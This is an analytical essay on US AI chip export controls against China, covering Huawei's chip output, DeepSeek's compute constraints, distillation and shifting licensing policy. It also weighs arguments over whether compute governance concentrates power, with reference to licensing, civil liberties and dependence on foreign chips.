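Compute thresholds in American law do little to restrain developers in China. The United States has instead tried to limit Chinese AI by withholding chips. From October 2022 on, opponents argued that this would cost American companies revenue, push China to build its own chips, and make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on AI when they needed to.

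### What each side expected

In August 2022, after the government told Nvidia of the coming restrictions, the company warned investors that about $400 million of sales in a single quarter were at risk. Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, expected the October rule to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. China's foreign ministry complained the day after the rule was issued that it would obstruct scientific exchange and hurt American companies too. In January 2023, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, told Bloomberg that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them, though it would take time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in May that China would likewise make its own chips if it could not buy them.

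Supporters of denial, such as Allen, replied that the restrictions on chipmaking machines would make it hard for Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also treats these machines as a key input that China lacks.

The two forecasts partly concern different periods. Wennink expected China to succeed eventually, while the denial camp wanted to hold it back during the years when AI was advancing fastest. A weak Chinese chip industry in 2026 would support the denial camp's forecast without refuting Wennink's.

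### What Huawei can make

The 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories from reaching the 16/14-nanometre generation, but in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Progress has been slow since then. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, blames the equipment controls for keeping SMIC at 7 nanometres. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch does not expect Chinese-made lithography machines to change this before 2030.

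Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, calls its products Ascend. The current one, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip equals about 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is:

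(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.038

That is less than 4 per cent, or 880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million. The top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent. The comparison uses rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. The United States restricted exports of HBM in December 2024. Epoch's estimate for 2026 divides up as follows:

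| Chip | Probable source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, but a slower type than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

If each of the 1.07 million 950s equals half an H100, they supply about 535,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The older but faster 910Cs supply the other 345,000. Adding the 950DTs with smuggled memory gives the part of Huawei's output that depends on stockpiles and smuggling:

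(345,000 + 40,000) ÷ 880,000 ≈ 44 per cent

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own.

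The processors in earlier Ascend chips were often made abroad too. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The growth in Huawei's output up to 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

Memory also complicates the denial camp's claim about equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced factories could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2026, and could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. If that is right, the equipment controls kept the processors mediocre but still allowed SMIC to make them in large numbers. The tightest limit on quantity was the supply of memory, which the United States did not restrict until two years after the first rule.

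Forecasts of Huawei's production were also too low. The Commerce Department predicted 200,000 chips for 2025, and McGuire's main estimate was 400,000. Epoch now estimates 800,000, the number McGuire had used in a deliberately aggressive scenario. His conclusion still holds, because even in that scenario Huawei would have made only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

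Huawei plans to double performance with each new generation of chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, and that the company admits supply cannot keep up with demand. Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

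Huawei is more competitive at inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. At the prices Epoch assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch's estimate of the year's production. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips.

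### The lost market

The industry was right that it would lose customers in China. Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of the country's AI compute before the controls. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites figures from the research firm Bernstein that show Nvidia's market share falling from 39 per cent in 2024 to a projected 8 per cent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 per cent. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Russian report *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) quotes Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China.

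Nvidia's annual revenue still rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, because customers outside China wanted more chips than it could make. The lasting harm may be that Chinese programmers learn to use Huawei's software and see no reason to switch back. Beijing is partly responsible, since it has discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

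### What DeepSeek did with its chips

Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips that they acquired before the rules or through gaps in them. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. They later bought others legally, smuggled some and rented more abroad. Nobody has a reliable total. For scale, OpenAI alone had nearly twice as much computing capacity at the end of 2025 as Huawei will produce in 2026. McGuire adds that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

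DeepSeek shows how much a skilled team could do with such stockpiles. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 rule. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding experiments and salaries. The engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

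In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When its R1 reasoning model became famous in January 2025, however, many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. The paper makes the narrower claim that V3.2 has less knowledge of the world than leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute.

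A company has little reason to advertise a weakness like this, so these statements are fairly good evidence that the controls hurt. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had also tried an alternative, Huawei's chips, and delayed a new model after failing to train it on them. But a chip shortage can also encourage developers to find methods that need less computing power. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers can use them too, on far more hardware.

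### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap between the chip industries. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Its data for late 2025 also include estimates of training compute, some of them speculative:

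| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 FLOP | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 FLOP | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, and less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4.

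Other measures from 2026 show a narrower gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models in Stanford's AI Index, though a small difference in scores can still represent months of work. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that on 35 tests Moonshot chose itself, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12.

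Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to the national gap. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but none of these comparisons includes the models released this autumn.

This is awkward for the denial camp. McGuire expected China to become more short of compute over time, and its models have still not fallen further behind. Part of the explanation is that following is cheaper than leading. If the compute needed for a given result falls 3.2-fold a year, the rate that earlier estimates support best, a developer seven months behind needs about half as much:

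3.2^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

Chinese developers seem to have managed with much less than half. Either algorithms are improving faster than that estimate, or American developers use their chips less carefully, or the Chinese developers are getting help.

### How much of the catching-up is distillation?

Much of the dispute over such help concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that an American official believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own account, since the official's makes the chip controls look sound and the developers' gives their engineers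 more of the credit.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

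These documents show that the practice is common, but most of their examples concern smaller models or particular skills. They do not show how much of Kimi K3's or DeepSeek's performance came from training on American models' answers. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now also build products on Chinese open-weight models.

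Chinese models have never led Epoch's index, but this does not settle the dispute, because either copying or innovating with too few chips would explain it. If distillation is the main cause, tighter chip controls would do little about it, and American companies would have to get better at detecting customers who collect answers in bulk.

### A policy that kept changing

The United States has also changed its chip policy so often since 2024 that there is no single policy to evaluate. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries would have had a national limit of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, with ways for approved companies to exceed it:

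790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 per H100 ≈ 49,000 H100s

The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

US policy on chip sales to China also changed direction. After the October 2023 revision, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits, with good memory but slow arithmetic. The administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, which McGuire thought was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better.

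If so, it worked, because on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. By McGuire's figures, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum under the existing thresholds. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

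BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000, and both companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The *Washington Post* counted 580,000 Nvidia chips among the approvals, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Few of the approved chips arrived, and the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

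Shipments stalled early in the year while Beijing promoted domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, dates the first deliveries to August. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, a seventh of the number approved.

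On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China despite having US approval, but she did not explain why. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes the scrutiny of Nvidia's sales after the Huang scandal. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company has also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

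In early December 2026, the most advanced American chips remain banned in China. The H200 is legal with a licence, but Nvidia is not shipping it, and the new BIS rule restricts renting chips abroad. Congress may tighten the policy again. The Associated Press describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

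### China without the controls

A fair test of the restrictions would compare China with how it would have developed without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing it with the years before 2022 is a poor substitute, because China was already developing its own chips. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. ChatGPT also appeared weeks after the October 2022 rule, and would have increased Chinese demand for AI chips and subsidies for making them even without the restrictions.

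A rough calculation is still useful. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers took 20 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship in 2026, they would get:

23 million × 0.20 = 4.6 million H100-equivalents

This is about five times Huawei's output for the year. Beijing might have limited such purchases, and Nvidia might have sent more of its scarce chips elsewhere. But the figure would have to be too high by a very large factor for the controls to have increased China's supply of compute, so they have almost certainly reduced it so far.

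The controls' effect on Chinese models is much less certain, because leaks, stockpiles and distillation all weakened it. Supporters can argue that a stricter policy would have worked better, since it remained legal to sell China the A800 for a year and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for more than two. Critics can answer that any such policy should be expected to leak. The controls also gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and money to improve its chips. It will not be clear whether that produces a real competitor until after 2030, when Epoch thinks Chinese lithography machines might appear.

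### Refusing chips or trading them

The prediction about cooperation has fared worse than the others. China signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the rules. It complained about American restrictions at talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that November Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, though the Chinese side made no firm commitments. These were all declarations or conversations, and neither government has yet asked the other to accept inspectors in its data centres.

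Any such request would probably involve the trade that Shavit suggested, restricted chips in return for verified limits on their use. The controls make that offer possible, because China has no reason to accept inspections for something it can buy freely. But they also weaken the offer over time, because each year without the restricted chips gives Chinese companies more reason to switch to Huawei, whose chips have no American security features and are made in factories that American inspectors cannot enter.

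The H200 licences show how easily a government can use this bargaining power for other ends. Washington required checks on customers, but its main demand was a quarter of the revenue, and it set no limit on what Chinese developers could train. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips suggests that the offer may already be worth less than it was in 2023. After the dispute over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that reports to foreign inspectors would be even harder to sell in China.

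## Does control over compute concentrate power?

In 2023, the main objection of several critics of compute governance was that whoever controls access to a scarce resource can use that control for purposes unrelated to safety. President Trump, for example, could later ask for a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China because Nvidia needed his government's permission to sell the chips there.

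Critics often made three claims together: that rules for AI developers favour the big companies already in the market, that monitoring computation threatens privacy and civil liberties, and that the countries controlling chip production gain power over other countries. These problems can occur separately. For example, a government can ban chip exports without monitoring its own citizens, and a register of every gaming computer would invade people's privacy without favouring big AI companies.

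### Licences and who holds them

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build neural networks, made the most sweeping version of the argument. In May 2023 he co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which argued that the people who control a technology have historically been more dangerous than the technology itself. That July, his *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) applied the idea to "Frontier AI Regulation", a new white paper by Anderljung and others that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and licences for deploying and perhaps developing them.

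Howard argued that people can misuse any general-purpose tool, whether a computer, a pen or an AI model. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the full model, as would anyone who stole it. They could retrain it for any purpose and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow.

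He then considered two cases. If AI is only a fairly valuable technology, the licences are unnecessary and do limited harm. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case the licences were meant for, a few companies will have power that even governments cannot check. The licensing board would itself be one of the most powerful bodies in the world, and people who crave power would try to join it.

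This argument is strong because it accepts the other side's premise. The more dangerous a model is, the more dangerous it is for only a few people to have it. But Howard's alternative, open models that everyone can use and study, depends on wide access helping defenders at least as much as attackers. He relied on the record of open-source software, where many people can read the code and find security flaws. Programmers can often fix such a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer.

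Howard also wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and require people to disclose when they connect an AI system to such facilities. He thought securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more practical case in June, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to watch data centres, and as training got cheaper it would have to watch more of them. Their example was an early version of Falcon, then one of the best open models:

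384 A100s × 60 days × 24 hours × $1.44 per chip-hour ≈ $800,000

That is the lowest price they found. At the highest, $4.10, the same run would cost about $2.3 million, which many companies could still afford. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licences for only the very largest models might be more feasible, but thought such licences would gain a few years at most. Heim also expected compute governance only to gain time, so the dispute is largely about whether a delay of a few years justifies the powers it requires.

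They also described how a concentrated market affects ordinary users. When thousands of apps rely on one model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If many employers screen applications with the same model, a candidate it scores poorly may be rejected by all of them. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss. Some of this was already happening without licences, since thousands of apps used GPT-3.5, but licences could make it harder for alternatives to appear.

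### Which companies the rules have covered

The usual reply to the complaint about incumbents is that a high threshold affects hardly anyone else. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond a consumer, a university laboratory or a start-up. Their own assumptions give a much higher figure. They used a chip speed of 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s, 30 per cent utilization and $5.60 per chip-hour:

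10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.9×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 93.5 million chip-hours

93.5 million × $5.60 ≈ $520 million

The $100 million figure fits a training run the size of GPT-4, which used about a fifth of 10^26 operations. Even at $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $138 million, so the point about consumers and universities still holds. The point about start-ups does not hold, because xAI, the first company known to have passed 10^26, was less than two years old at the time, although few start-ups have a backer as wealthy as Elon Musk.

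BIS also expected to deal with very few companies when it proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters under the October 2023 executive order. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is:

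5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work

Nobody who can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations would give up because of that. The proposal never took effect because Trump revoked the executive order first. The state laws that followed also put most of their duties on large companies. California's stricter requirements, for example, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

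The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and covers more developers. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the voluntary code of practice for the AI Act. Signing does not mean a company is above the threshold, because the code also covers transparency and copyright for general-purpose models of any size. According to the European Commission, only the safety chapter is specific to the most advanced models.

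A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. One company can own many of these models, so the number of companies will grow more slowly. Even so, the reply that the threshold affects hardly anyone becomes weaker each year it stays fixed.

None of this tests Howard's main fear, because none of the compute thresholds that became law requires permission to train a model. A licence would be much harder on newcomers than a report. Suppose a new company has rented 32,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 operations and has to wait for approval:

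32,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $1.5 million per day

A two-month wait would cost a new developer about $92 million. It would cost an established developer much less, because that developer could use the same chips to serve its customers in the meantime. The evidence since 2023 therefore suggests that reporting duties do little to protect incumbents, and leaves the objection to licensing about as strong as before.

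Open models have improved more than Howard could have foreseen in July 2023, when he judged the best of them to be about as good as the cheaper commercial models. In early 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. But an open model needs chips to run on, and its developer can decide not to publish the next one. *Open for Business* (2023), which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute co-wrote, found that even the most open systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or real competition. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between open and closed AI a false one, because different companies control the chips, the labour and the other components.

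### Critics who wanted more intervention

AI Now shared Howard's concern about concentrated power but wanted the government to do much more about it. Its report *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) traced the problem through the supply chain. Start-ups needed cloud credits or contracts from the big technology companies, some of which sold competing AI products. Nvidia's customers had learned to use its CUDA software, which made it hard to switch to another company's chips.

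Their proposals included:

- separating cloud companies from both chip design and AI development;
- separating Nvidia's software from its chips, or requiring it to work with competitors' chips;
- making compute providers treat all customers equally, as railways and telephone companies have had to;
- blocking harmful mergers early.

They cited Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, which it abandoned in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission intervened. They were also suspicious of subsidies, including NAIRR, because public money could end up with the dominant suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted some regulation, and just over two weeks after their post against licensing, they argued in another that generative AI companies must publish transparency reports. Of these critics, only Howard comes close to opposing compute policy in general, and even he supported rules on how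 people use AI.

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that competition law can use the same properties of compute that attracted safety researchers. If a regulator orders a company to transfer staff to a competitor, the staff can quit, and ordering it to share data may violate customers' privacy. Data centres are easier to count, sell or open to competitors. Belfield and Hua also warned that if chip companies agree on common security features, as their own field has proposed, a badly designed agreement could shut out new manufacturers.

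One company's terms of sale could now have a similar effect. Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States, which are smaller competitors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to run its monitoring software. The requirement has a good reason, since Megaspeed was a neocloud, but it also lets the main supplier of AI chips see into its customers' data centres.

AI Now's proposals would affect compute governance differently. If Google had to separate its AI developer from its cloud business, the developer would become an ordinary customer, and identity checks would no longer depend on Google checking itself. A duty to treat customers equally would stop cloud companies from refusing people at their own discretion. Sastry and colleagues did not want the companies to have that discretion either, because they profit from accepting customers. They preferred to have regulators set the conditions.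 But breaking up the cloud companies themselves would create more providers, making it easier to split a large training run among them.

No such break-up has happened so far. Belfield and Hua gave Amazon 32 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 per cent and Google 8 per cent, or 61 per cent together. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put them at 29, 20 and 13 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, or 62 per cent. The two sets may not be strictly comparable, and both cover all cloud services, but they are not evidence that compute rules made this market more concentrated.

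AI chips are a separate market. The clearest change in that market was that Huawei largely replaced Nvidia as the dominant seller in China, as a result of export controls and the Chinese government's response to them.

Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, saw a healthier market for AI computing, with many providers, customers who used several at once, newcomers whose revenue was more than doubling, and signs of falling prices. But the newcomers' revenue could double and still be tiny next to Amazon's, and GPU rental prices rose in early 2026. The consultancy also said that conditions might differ for the initial training of large models, which matters most here. The OECD found that several layers of the supply chain were highly concentrated and that companies were trying to control more than one of them. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi discuss how firms might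 extend their power from one layer to the next.

The AI Now Institute has since become less confident that policy alone can change this. In its *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Amba Kak says policy measures will fail unless people build power from below.

### What the guardrails protect

The civil-liberties objection is strongest when it concerns ordinary people's computers. Howard argued that controls on data centres could not work alone, because volunteers could train a model together over the internet. By his account, gaming computers had more total computing capacity than AI data centres in 2023, and projects such as Folding@home had already linked many of them for scientific work. A government would therefore have to monitor everyone to enforce its limit. Shavit had called such policing of personal computers unacceptable, and Howard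 replied that the rules would not work without it.

Sastry and colleagues took the danger seriously. They called compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Hackers might take over a mechanism for shutting chips down remotely, and companies might get officials to use their new powers against competitors. They proposed five guardrails:

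- exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI;
- collect as little information as possible and use technology that protects privacy;
- control compute in advance only when later fines or compensation would be inadequate, as with catastrophes;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
- write limits on officials' powers into law, with safeguards such as court review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

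The exclusion of small users answers most of the privacy objection for now. Customers who rent tens of thousands of AI chips are companies, and identity checks on them reveal little about anyone's private life. Howard's volunteers also face a technical problem. In a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of updates takes up 200 gigabytes. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, sending it once takes:

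200×10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (20×10^6 bits/s) = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

Ordinary training requires many thousands of such exchanges. Researchers can compress the updates and send them less often, so this barrier is not permanent. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still considered it infeasible to train on large numbers of scattered gaming chips.

The exclusion will become harder to keep as algorithms improve, because people will be able to train today's dangerous models on hardware that the guardrail exempts. Sastry and colleagues accept this and want society to use the large, governable computers to prepare defences first. A frightened government might instead extend its monitoring to smaller machines, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. The guardrails are advice, and a later legislature can ignore them. Rules can also spread, as the chip export controls did when they expanded from China and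 Macau to dozens of other countries within about a year.

Governments have adopted the procedural guardrails unevenly, and the EU has gone furthest. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold, but they can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules in August 2026 and has a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The yearly review is largely missing. California will require an annual report on its definitions from 2027, but the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 since 2024.

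American export controls have the weakest safeguards. The law that authorizes them exempts them from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review, and BIS brought its November 2026 remote-access rule into force before taking comments. The legal safeguards would protect hardly anyone in a country without independent courts.

### Countries that buy their chips from others

The procedural safeguards do least for people outside the country that sets the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe these safeguards as domestic. A Malaysian data-centre company, for example, can submit a comment to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, but Malaysian voters cannot remove the bureau's officials.

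The United States came close to using this power on a large scale with the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip sales to most countries outside a group of close allies. A country's place on Washington's list would have affected how large an AI industry it could build. Trump withdrew the rule. The November 2026 rule is narrower, but it requires licences for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, whose governments had no vote on it.

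Other countries had begun to worry about dependence on American technology before either rule. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2022 Japan's competition authority cited the growing dominance of American cloud companies as a reason to invest in domestic alternatives. France had paid for the Jean Zay supercomputer, which an international group of researchers used to train BLOOM, an open language model about the size of GPT-3. In 2023 the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel announced €200 million for French AI, including computing power supplied through a partnership with Nvidia.

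Britain planned a £900 million supercomputer and £100 million of direct chip purchases. At an exchange rate of $1.27 and $40,000 per chip, the chip budget would buy:

£100 million × 1.27 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 3,200 chips

Britain planned to buy a tenth of the chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, all from the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The purchase made Britain less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but the country still needed the US government's permission to buy more chips.

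Even the United States cannot easily secure an independent supply of chips. Its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, and TSMC planned a $40 billion investment in Arizona. But Vipra and Myers West noted in 2023 that the chips made there would still go back to Taiwan for packaging.

Sastry and colleagues sketched one way to share the power, in which a very large training run would need approval from several parties, possibly including other governments. The parties would need to know enough about the run to judge it, which could expose the developer's secrets, and any party with a veto could use it to hold back a competitor.
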